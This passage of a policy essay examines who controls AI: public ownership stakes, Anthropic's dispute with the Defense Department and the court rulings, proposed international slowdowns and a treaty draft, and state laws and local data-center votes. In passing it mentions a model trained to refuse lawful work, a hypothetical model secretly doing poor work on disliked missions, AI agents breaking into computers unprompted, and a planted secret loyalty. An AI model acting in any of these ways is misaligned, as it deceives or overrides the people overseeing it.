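This is a good argument against leaving the companies alone, but it doesn't show that the public should own them, because a government can regulate a company it doesn't own. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a drug off the market without choosing the manufacturer's chief executive.

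### Stakes with less power attached

Norway gets income from companies without running them. Its oil fund, the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, owns small stakes in thousands of companies. It invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of the votes in any company. The fund votes at shareholder meetings and excludes some companies on ethical grounds, but Norwegian politicians can't use it to take over an employer at home. Sanders's commission would hold five times Norway's maximum voting share, in companies central to its own country's economy, with instructions to steer them.

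OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. The bill cites this proposal as support, but the passage it quotes is about money. Sanders told reporters that he wanted to go further than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Anthropic also suggested a fund, partly to "shape the sector's behavior", which is closer to what Sanders wants.

Trump also likes the idea of public stakes. That June he told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become "a partner" in the companies. His administration had already taken stakes in more than a dozen companies, according to the American Action Forum. One is a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the company's headquarters abroad.

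A golden share in an AI company could give the government a single veto, for example over releasing a model that had failed a safety test. This would be a narrower power than anything Sanders proposes, although a president might use the veto to extract other favors from the company.

Full nationalization would go further than Sanders does. The American precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the nuclear weapons plants. If the government owned the AI companies, officials could stop any project at once, but the public would depend entirely on the government to restrain its own use of the AI it built.

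### Two limits in a contract

The Defense Department tried to gain control over how it could use Anthropic's model, Claude, without owning any of the company. American defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but they always barred mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", meaning weapons that select and kill people without human involvement.

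That autumn, the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to kill without supervision. He also said that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers hadn't considered when they wrote existing law. For example, the government can buy location records from data brokers. Analysts could never have read all those records, but an AI system could combine them into profiles of nearly everyone.

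The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. If both sides meant what they said, they mainly disagreed about who should set the limits.

On February 24, 2026, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense. Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the department had other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power over" it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that might expose the military to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct private industry for national defense, to compel the company to provide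 Claude without the limits. Using the act would mean treating Claude as essential to national defense, which is hard to reconcile with labeling its maker a security risk.

Two days later Amodei said that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On the afternoon of the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the supply chain label and barred defense contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The department then canceled its contracts with Anthropic, though it required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. Anthropic told the courts that it could lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

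### Two courts

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it publicly, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and said only that it no longer trusted Anthropic. Lin noted that officials had kept negotiating with the company right after the ban, and were still discussing work on its newer model, Mythos. She didn't question the department's right to buy AI elsewhere.

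The appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the case about the other law and was more favorable to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the label while the case went on, because it thought keeping judges out of military purchasing during an active conflict mattered more than financial harm to one company. On September 25 it upheld the label by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the Pentagon considered necessary and allowed under its contract. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law wasn't aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront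 enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The two rulings also emphasize different facts. Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only on paper, and that Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no hidden access to change it after delivery. Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, so it could train the next one to refuse more. Both descriptions are accurate. The worry about future versions is reasonable, because a buyer can't read a model's weights to learn what it will refuse. But that worry applies to every AI supplier, and the department blacklisted only Anthropic, the one that had argued with it in public.

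On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request a week later, arguing that Hegseth had announced his decision first and found reasons afterward, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on November 18. The court hadn't decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

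Unless the full court intervenes, the department can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work its contractors do for it. The appeals court's ruling doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

### Should a company be able to refuse?

The government's best argument is that voters elected the president, not Amodei. Congress decides what the military may lawfully do, and a supplier that forbids some of it is making policy. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, accepts that a company may criticize the government or turn down its business, but he objects to one that "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology the military depends on (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Even people who like Anthropic's two limits might hate the limits another company sets. If a company's executives opposed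 defending Taiwan and barred the military from using their model there, few people would call that a safeguard for democracy.

The best argument for the company is that if AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse a ruler, the people who build the AI may be among the last whose cooperation the government needs. "Lawful" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because government lawyers are usually the first to decide what the law allows, sometimes in secret.

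A company gains less power by refusing the government when the government has other suppliers. Hegseth said he had many. If that was true, Anthropic could withhold its own product but could not veto military policy. If only one company could build the most capable AI, it would have a real veto, and the public would have good reason to take that veto away. So it seems reasonable to let companies refuse as long as several of them could do the job.

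A supplier's refusal that barely hinders the government also does little to protect the public, because another supplier will do the work. Refusing would matter more if many suppliers did it. That is possible, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

A company that refuses a government request should also have to do so openly. Anthropic put its limits in a contract, which the department could read before it paid. If the company had secretly trained Claude to do poor work on missions it disliked, it would have been deceiving an elected government, and the supply chain label would have been accurate.

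The government's punishment is harder to defend than its demand. The government could have ended the contract and hired someone else, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the switch. By trying to cut Anthropic off from its other customers, it warned every other supplier that it might do the same to them if they disagreed. The former officials argue in their brief that companies will stop building in safeguards if the department can blacklist them for any safeguard it dislikes.

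### What would check the government instead

If companies can't refuse, something else has to restrain the government, and Congress could do it by writing the two limits into law. The limits would bind every supplier and the department itself, and if they were wrong, voters could blame someone they had elected. A law would also end the argument about what "lawful" covers. The department's 2023 policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force, but that wording doesn't ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its policies. Legislation is the most democratic solution, although it depends on members of Congress being willing to limit a president of their own party.

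Courts offer some protection, but here they acted slowly and disagreed with each other. Lin's final ruling came six months after Trump's order. Both courts were deciding whether to protect a company, not whether the government may use AI to watch Americans or to kill without supervision. Someone the government secretly watches may never learn enough to sue.

Officials and soldiers can still refuse unlawful orders, and voters can punish a president they think has gone too far. Both checks depend on someone finding out what the government is doing. Secrecy kept most Americans out of the debate over the hydrogen bomb, and military uses of AI are likely to be secret too.

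### The commission and the department compared

| | Sanders's commission (proposed) | The Defense Department and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Seven commissioners cast half the votes; executives still run the companies | The president and the secretary decide what the military buys; Anthropic decides what it will sell |
| Who can veto? | The commission can block mergers and charter changes; the other owners can too, if enough of them vote together | Anthropic can withhold its own product but not a rival's; courts can strike down a punishment |
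| Who can remove the deciders? | The president, probably at will | Voters can remove the president, and the president can remove the secretary; Anthropic's board can remove its executives |
| How far does their power reach? | Large American AI companies, and indirectly everyone who uses their models | The department's purchases and its contractors' work for it; anyone the military might watch or attack |
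| Can it be undone? | Congress could repeal the law, though selling trillions of dollars of stock would take years | The secretary could lift the label in a day, but nobody can undo a killing |

If Sanders's bill had been law in February 2026, Trump might not have needed the supply chain label. If the commissioners had feared for their jobs, he could have controlled half the votes at Anthropic, and perhaps enough board seats to replace Amodei with someone who would sign. Anthropic was able to sue the government because its owner and board were separate from the government. Congress could reduce this danger by giving the fund non-voting shares, or a veto over a short list of dangerous acts, and preventing the president from controlling the rest of the company.

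## An agreed slowdown of AI development

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was about what one government could make one company do. A slowdown has to cover every leading developer, because a company or country that stops alone falls behind. Someone has to know what each developer is training, be able to order a halt, and have some way to make foreign developers halt too. By late November 2026 people had proposed ways to do all of this, but the companies had promised only to police themselves, and the American and Chinese governments had mostly agreed to keep talking.

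### The employees' letter

By June 2026, leaders of AI companies were asking for outside control. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. Amodei proposed a government agency that could block a model or pull it from the market, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Outside testers would first check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or automate research that could make those dangers worse.

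On July 28, after AI agents had broken into other companies' computers without being told to, employees of the leading developers published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signers. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) reported that the letter had 1,324 signers by August 2, including Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start a rival.

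The Institute for Progress, a think tank, finds three claims in the letter: companies are close to fully automating AI research, automating it would be seriously risky, and building the option to slow down is a good way to address that risk. The signers wanted the US government to support international work on the technical and legal means of slowing down, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed this proposal, which it could do without giving up anything now. It said that the world might need to slow down "at some point in the future", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

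The employees turned to the government because of a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Every company might prefer that they all slow down, but whatever the others do, each one gains by carrying on, so they all carry on. An agreement changes this only if a company would lose more by cheating than it would gain.

A little algebra shows how good the inspectors would have to be. Suppose a developer gains *G* by secretly breaking the agreement and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, and suppose they catch a fraction *d* of cheaters. Cheating pays on average if

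(1 − d) × G > d × L, or equivalently d < G / (G + L)

If the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, inspectors need to catch half of all cheaters to deter cheating. If the gain is nine times the penalty, they need to catch 90%, and if it is 99 times the penalty, 99%. A country that expects superintelligence to make it supreme would expect a very large gain. It might also expect to finish before anyone could punish it, which brings the penalty close to zero. Inspectors therefore have to find a forbidden project early enough to stop it, which is much harder than finding it eventually.

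### Who would write the limits

Placing outside evaluators inside companies is the only one of the three steps in Amodei's September essay that could start without an agreement. Evaluators can see what a company is training, but they can't order it to stop unless a law or contract gives them that power.

Knowing more about rivals might speed up the race. In a simple mathematical model from 2016, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that AI teams can take more risks when they know more about one another's abilities. A team that learns it is just behind is tempted to skip precautions to get ahead. The model leaves out most of what matters in a real race, but it is a reason to agree on limits before publishing too much about who is winning.

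Amodei next proposes that companies in democratic countries accept common limits. They probably can't do this alone, since competitors who agree on how fast to release products risk breaking antitrust law. The government would have to permit the agreement, and it would write the limits with the companies that have to obey them.

Scott, who criticized the open-weights letter for leaving ownership untouched, objects that pacing could make the few frontier firms indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Regulators already depend on those firms for technical knowledge, and expensive tests and reports would burden universities and small developers most. He notes that the employees' letter doesn't say who would decide when to slow down, what would trigger a slowdown, or who would oversee the companies. He accepts that some coordinated restraint may be necessary.

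This is a strong objection to a slowdown that the companies design themselves. A speed limit also tends to keep whoever is ahead in the lead, because nobody may overtake. But regulators can learn from companies without letting them decide. The Cambridge board listened to the universities' scientists for months and then imposed conditions the universities hadn't wanted. And not every rule favors big firms. A cap on the size of training runs would restrict only those that can afford very large ones.

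The White House accord, signed later in September, leaves even more to the companies. The six signers promised to police themselves, but their promises don't limit how fast they may develop AI. If an auditor reported that a company was being reckless, its executives could carry on anyway, and the company could drop out of the accord without breaking any law.

### Washington and Beijing

Amodei's last step, an agreement with authoritarian countries, depends above all on China. On September 25, during a visit by President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to alert each other to incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's government published nearly the same text the next day. The American version uses the term "super intelligence",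 Trump's name for AI in general, so the dialogue is not specifically about AI that far exceeds human abilities.

Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called at the meeting for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Trump said the next day that they had agreed to "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what these would be or when negotiations would start.

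The only specific result Bessent reported was that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The scope of the new promise is unclear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent referring first to "any military decisions" and then only to "major military actions". Using a drone that picks its own target might break the first version of the promise but not the second. Either version would be hard to check, because a rival can't see whether an officer studied the AI's advice or approved it without review.

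Nothing announced so far limits what either country may train. The United States is trying to slow China without its agreement. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, including those on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and China objected. Bessent said American companies needed to stay ahead. The restrictions give the United States something to trade in a negotiation, but they encourage China to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to trace. The Institute for Progress wants the American government to use the new dialogue to prepare ways of verifying a later agreement.

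### What a treaty would forbid

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, and want a halt that could last decades, which goes much further than Amodei's pacing. The agreement would let people keep using existing AI. The researchers admit that no government is ready to sign it, and suggest starting with smaller measures to build confidence.

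Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so the draft limits the amount of computation instead:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |

Developers also couldn't use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Governments can't recall open weights, but this rule might let them stop users from making large improvements to them.

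Grok 4 used about 500 times the maximum these limits allow. The volunteer-trained Covenant and Agora models would both have fallen in the middle band. The draft treaty would probably have stopped them anyway, because it counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster and allows large clusters only in monitored buildings. It would therefore end large-scale decentralized training.

A fixed limit on the size of runs is hard to abuse because it is the same for everyone. But the draft treaty allows larger runs for uses like medicine and self-driving cars if its technical body considers them safe, and an official could grant these exceptions as favors. Either the United States or China could veto an exception, though, so neither could quietly exempt its own army.

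### Counting the chips

Chips are much easier to find than computer files. Anyone holding chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a declared building. Each country would have 120 days to gather and list such chips, with serial numbers where possible, and would update the list every 90 days. It would need permission to move any listed chip, and would have to treat broken ones as working until someone certified their destruction.

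Before a run in the middle band, the developer would submit all its code and data. Inspectors from both countries would have to be in the building and approve the run in writing, and either side could refuse. The inspectors could not take data away.

The draft estimates that 16 H100s need about a week for 10²² operations and would need almost two years to reach the upper limit, so a small hidden cluster isn't much of a threat. A data center with 100,000 H100s would pass the limit in under three hours, and could match the computation used to train Grok 4 in about eight weeks. In 1946 Baruch thought a country that seized an atomic plant might need a year to make a bomb. Scher and colleagues concede that letting countries keep their chips leaves little time to react, and that destroying the chips and the factories might extend that time to a decade or more. They let countries keep the chips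 so that people could go on using today's AI.

Inspection could be abused. A list of data centers would help an enemy sabotage them, and inspectors might see trade secrets, medical records or bank details in the training data. But ordinary people's computers fall well below the threshold. Countries can also share the work easily, since each can inspect the other's buildings and still use its own satellites and spies. In the 1980s and 1990s, American and Soviet inspectors monitored missile sites in each other's countries in a similar way.

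### Restricting research

A limit on computation gets weaker if researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take only 10²² in a little over four years, and its makers could train it without telling anyone. Eventually inspectors would have to watch home computers. A single idea can also bring years of savings at once. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed to about a seventh.

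The draft also bans research that would advance progress toward superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Training runs in the middle band could use only methods from an approved list.

The power to decide which ideas are too risky to publish is the most dangerous one in the treaty. An official who holds it can also suppress research that embarrasses the government, and a scientist who objects might lose the right to work, as Oppenheimer lost his security clearance. This power is also harder for countries to divide than chip inspection. The two governments could agree on a list of forbidden subjects, but each would police its own scientists, so an American inspector in Beijing could do little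 for a Chinese researcher punished under the treaty for political reasons.

The paper also treats the ban as undesirable, but finds no way to do without it. That reasoning holds if the halt has to last decades. A pause of a year or two, which Amodei's supporters might accept, could probably rely on counting chips without restricting researchers.

### Two governments with vetoes

An Executive Council would run the treaty. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and both would have to agree to any new action. The council would appoint a director for four years, renewable once, and could recall the director at any time. The director would run the technical body and could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

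Two rivals monitoring each other are a better safeguard than one authority promising to behave. But the council approves surprise inspections, and its unanimity rule appears to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. Baruch tried to prevent a similar problem in 1946 by insisting that no country could veto its own punishment. Scher and colleagues accept vetoes because neither country would sign without them, and they rely on each side's intelligence agencies to notice what the other is hiding.

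The vetoes also don't protect other countries. If the United States and China agreed to exempt themselves, no other member could stop them. Countries outside the treaty couldn't have unsupervised AI chips that might lead to superintelligence. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but would have no seat on the council. The authors hope it would accept inspection anyway, as it already does for its nuclear plants. The council could admit more countries, each with a veto. Each new veto would make abuse harder, but it would also make it harder to update the limits as the technology changed.

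### What happens to a violator

Members would first respond to a violation with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. The paper's summary doesn't specify all of these means. But the paper considers a single superintelligence built outside the treaty as dangerous as a large nuclear war, and a government that agreed might well bomb a data center to prevent one.

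The draft makes it easier to tell who has broken the rules by counting any unapproved AI work that exceeds the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owner says. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan treated an unlicensed uranium mine the same way. Inspectors don't have to argue about motives, but a powerful country could accuse a weaker one of a technical violation as an excuse to attack it.

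The treaty would avoid creating a world police force by having the two leading countries, China and the United States, each enforce it partly on their own. But this leaves the decision to use force with the governments most likely to abuse it. Requiring both to confirm a violation before either attacked anyone would protect small countries better, though either government could then shield an ally by refusing to confirm a violation. If China or the United States cheated, only the other would be strong enough to respond, and both have nuclear weapons.

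Scher and colleagues answer the objection that these measures invite authoritarian rule by arguing that doing nothing is worse. If a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, they say, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology ever made. This comparison is fair for someone who expects that to happen soon, but weaker for someone who doesn't. Their own view that a superintelligence built with present methods would obey nobody also weakens it. Their main argument for the treaty is human survival, and someone who doubts the danger has little reason to accept the tracking of researchers and the threat of force.

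### One project or several

The draft lets world leaders set their own conditions for ending the halt. One suggestion is a single AI project that the whole world can monitor. The treaty might therefore turn a power to forbid AI development into a monopoly on it.

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought compared one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can. If Western governments merged their countries' leading developers, those developers would stop racing one another. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A merged project with all the developers' chips might get far enough ahead to proceed carefully. Or China might feel threatened, merge its own companies and go faster.

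Security could also get better or worse. Guards would have fewer buildings to protect and could use military methods. But a single project would attract the best foreign spies, and one successful theft would give them everything the project had.

Hadshar and Davidson think the clearest drawback of a single project is that it concentrates power. When several companies have similar models, customers can switch, unhappy engineers can work for a rival, and outsiders with capable AI of their own have a chance of noticing that one company's system has been tampered with. In a single project, the same few people could build the model, test it and decide who gets it. If one of them planted a secret loyalty in the model, no competitor would have a comparable system to check it with.

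Forethought has also looked for ways to share a single project. In 2025, Hadshar and William MacAskill suggested Intelsat as a model. The United States and its allies founded it in 1964 to own and run communications satellites together, and members voted according to how much they had invested. The United States started with about 61% of the votes, but important decisions also needed partners with at least another 12.5%, so it could block any decision but couldn't make important ones alone.

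Voting shares limit power as long as everyone follows the rules, but the government of any country that hosts the computers could seize them. The consultants of 1946 planned to scatter atomic plants across countries for this reason, and an AI project could do the same with its data centers. That would help less than it would have with uranium, because a host country that copied the model's weights could run the model on other chips.

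If several AI projects worked under a common limit, companies could check one another, and none could gain by racing past the limit as long as inspectors caught violators early. Someone would still have to enforce the limit. Dickens concluded that his plan for giving everyone AI in small steps would also need an enforcer.

### Forbidding without building

In September a CBS interviewer asked Amodei whether he would give up his technology to the government. He said he would give it to "the right combination of governments", but that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He suggested that elected governments might oversee AI together, though he wasn't sure about handing it over and expected joint governance to take years to arrange.

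Lovely, who quotes the exchange in Obsolete, points out that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive within about a year. If both estimates are right, the companies will have it well before any group of governments can oversee it. Lovely doubts that Amodei would ever fully submit to governments, however many were involved. Amodei's worry is still reasonable, given what had just happened to his own company. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing unspecified national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Many of the people who lost access can't vote in the United States.

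The power to forbid a technology is still narrower than the power to build it. The order took two AI models away from foreigners, but it didn't by itself give American officials a weapon to use against them. A government that had built the models in its own laboratory could have both withheld them from foreigners and used them as weapons.

The difference disappears if the people who forbid a technology go on using it. The Council also mentions reports that Anthropic's engineers were working inside the National Security Agency on offensive cyber operations. A government that keeps a model for its spies and denies it to everyone else has much of the advantage of a monopoly. The MIRI draft has faults, but it deals with this problem better than the American order does. Its limit on new training would also apply to the American and Chinese governments, and each would have inspectors in the other's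 data centers. Both could still use the models they already had.

### The accord and the treaty compared

| | The White House accord | The MIRI treaty draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Each company, about its own models | The American and Chinese governments, with a technical body for daily decisions |
| Who can veto? | Nobody outside the company | Either government |
| Who can remove the deciders? | The company's board and owners | Voters can remove the American president but not China's leaders; the council can recall the director |
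| How far does their power reach? | Six American companies | AI research and every large group of AI chips in member countries, with pressure on everyone else |
| Can it be undone? | A company can drop out | The two governments can lift the limits together; either could quit and start training within hours |

Americans would have some control over such a treaty through their elected senators, two-thirds of whom would have to approve it. Its supporters would also have to defend it in public. The Chinese public would have no comparable say, and people in most other countries could at best vote for a government that has no seat on the council. People in those countries already have no vote on what American and Chinese companies build, but the treaty would make their exclusion official.

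An agreed halt would also be easier to leave than to join. American presidents have withdrawn from arms treaties without asking the Senate, so one election could end it.

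## State laws and local votes on AI and data centers

American states and towns can act on their own, while a treaty to slow AI would need two rival governments to agree. By late 2026, three states had passed safety laws for frontier models, and voters in about 40 places had limited data centers. Each of these governments answers to its own voters and holds little power, so together they avoid much of the concentration that critics of public control expect. They are also weak, because the states can make a company explain itself but can't stop it from releasing a model, and a town can refuse a data center but not a model trained elsewhere.

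### What the state laws let anyone do

California acted first with SB 53, which makes large developers publish a safety plan, report on their new models and tell the state about critical safety incidents (California Legislature, 2025). New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. According to the Daily Herald, the Illinois law is similar to the other two in most ways but also requires an outside auditor to check each large developer every year. That September, California added SB 813, which sets up a system for approving auditors.

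| Law | What developers must disclose | Outside audit | Penalty | Can anyone stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Safety plan, reports on new models, serious incidents | Not required | Up to $1 million | No |
| California SB 813 | Nothing new | Optional | None | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | Not required | The attorney general can sue | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as SB 53, with incidents reported within 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No |

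Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It covers only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would forbid training runs a hundredth the size of the Illinois threshold.

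The audit is the toughest requirement in any of these laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had failed to get it into the two earlier laws. The auditor checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan and the law's reporting rules, but the law doesn't say how safe a model has to be, so a company could write a careless plan, follow it exactly and pass. The fine for a first violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that has to be audited.

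Starting in January 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in Illinois until it files a form naming its owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a license, but the state can't reject a form because the model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Voters will see little of what the companies report. Incident reports and unredacted audits are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, and the yearly public summary, due from 2029, will give only anonymous totals. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity, so the bill wouldn't have covered the military uses that Anthropic and the Defense Department fought over.

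SB 813 requires a California agency to determine by 2028 how AI auditors can earn state approval. Developers do not have to hire an approved auditor, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A company might do so anyway, because a court can consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm from the company's model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. They may have wanted their rivals to face the same rules, but their support also suggests they didn't expect the law to burden them much.

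### Voting on the buildings

A column in The Progressive argues that data centers give the public leverage over AI companies. Data centers need land, permits, a grid connection, and a lot of electricity and water, and local and state officials control much of this. People with no influence over a company in California can therefore refuse it a site. The column calls for a moratorium on new capacity for training the largest models until enforceable safety standards exist.

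On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers and favored new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) cites a Ballotpedia count for the whole year, in which voters favored limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review for some industrial projects.

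These were mostly small elections. In *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, Slade, Stockton and colleagues count about 266,000 votes on local limits, or around 6,000 per measure, with 77% in favor. They write for More Perfect Union, which campaigns against the industry. Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026), so in many of the places that voted, people had already organized. But the opposition extends well beyond those places. In an August survey cited in The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), 75% of the public opposed data centers in their own communities.

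Few of the measures were outright bans. The New Republic counts at least six places that banned construction. Many of the others capped a data center's electricity use, typically at 25 megawatts, or paused approvals for a limited time, such as 180 days. One Kansas measure forbids data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. It lasts ten years, and only another public vote can lift it.

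Most of these voters were probably not voting on superintelligence. Jamil Davis, who knocked on doors in northern Florida for the group Black Voters Matter, told Mother Jones that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centers. A company that paid for its own power plant and used little water might satisfy many of its neighbors and still train a dangerous model. People all over the country use the chatbots but only the neighbors vote, so Masley's complaint about majority rule has some merit here, although the neighbors also bear the local costs.

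### How projects get around a refusal

In September 2025, the board of Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a developer's request to rezone farmland for a data center. The developer and the landowners sued, arguing that state law doesn't let a township exclude such a use entirely. The township settled the next month, accepting the project in return for limits on noise and water use, and money for fire departments and farmland. The data center, meant for OpenAI and Oracle, went ahead.

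A ballot measure can also come too late, because state law often protects projects that officials have already approved. National Law Review adds that when new data centers are harder to build, existing ones face less competition and can charge higher rents, which makes them more valuable. So these votes may help the companies that already own the most computing power.

A developer also needs only one town to say yes. Suppose it could build in any of 41 towns, and each has a 90% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them refuse is

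0.9⁴¹ ≈ 1.3%

Real towns copy one another, and some lack enough power or water, so a developer's odds are worse than that. Still, the towns that approve data centers will often be those that most need the tax revenue or have the least political influence. Data centers are already more likely to be in communities of color, according to Mother Jones.

The caps also restrict data centers more than they restrict the models trained in them. If each Nvidia H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, a 25-megawatt data center could hold about 18,000 of them. At the chip speed assumed in the treaty draft, those chips could train a model up to the Illinois threshold in about nine weeks. A company could also split the training across several such data centers.

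A statewide limit is harder to avoid, though developers can still build in other states or abroad. In 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, who had encouraged data centers to come, paused all new data center connections to the power grid during an energy audit, according to Slade and colleagues. Texas had more than 400 data centers, which used 8% of the state's power. Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate statewide moratorium on new approvals and construction. Data centers may not have decided the race, because Democrats did well across the country that day.

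### Washington's attempts to override the states

The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want a single national standard for AI. Congress can override state laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

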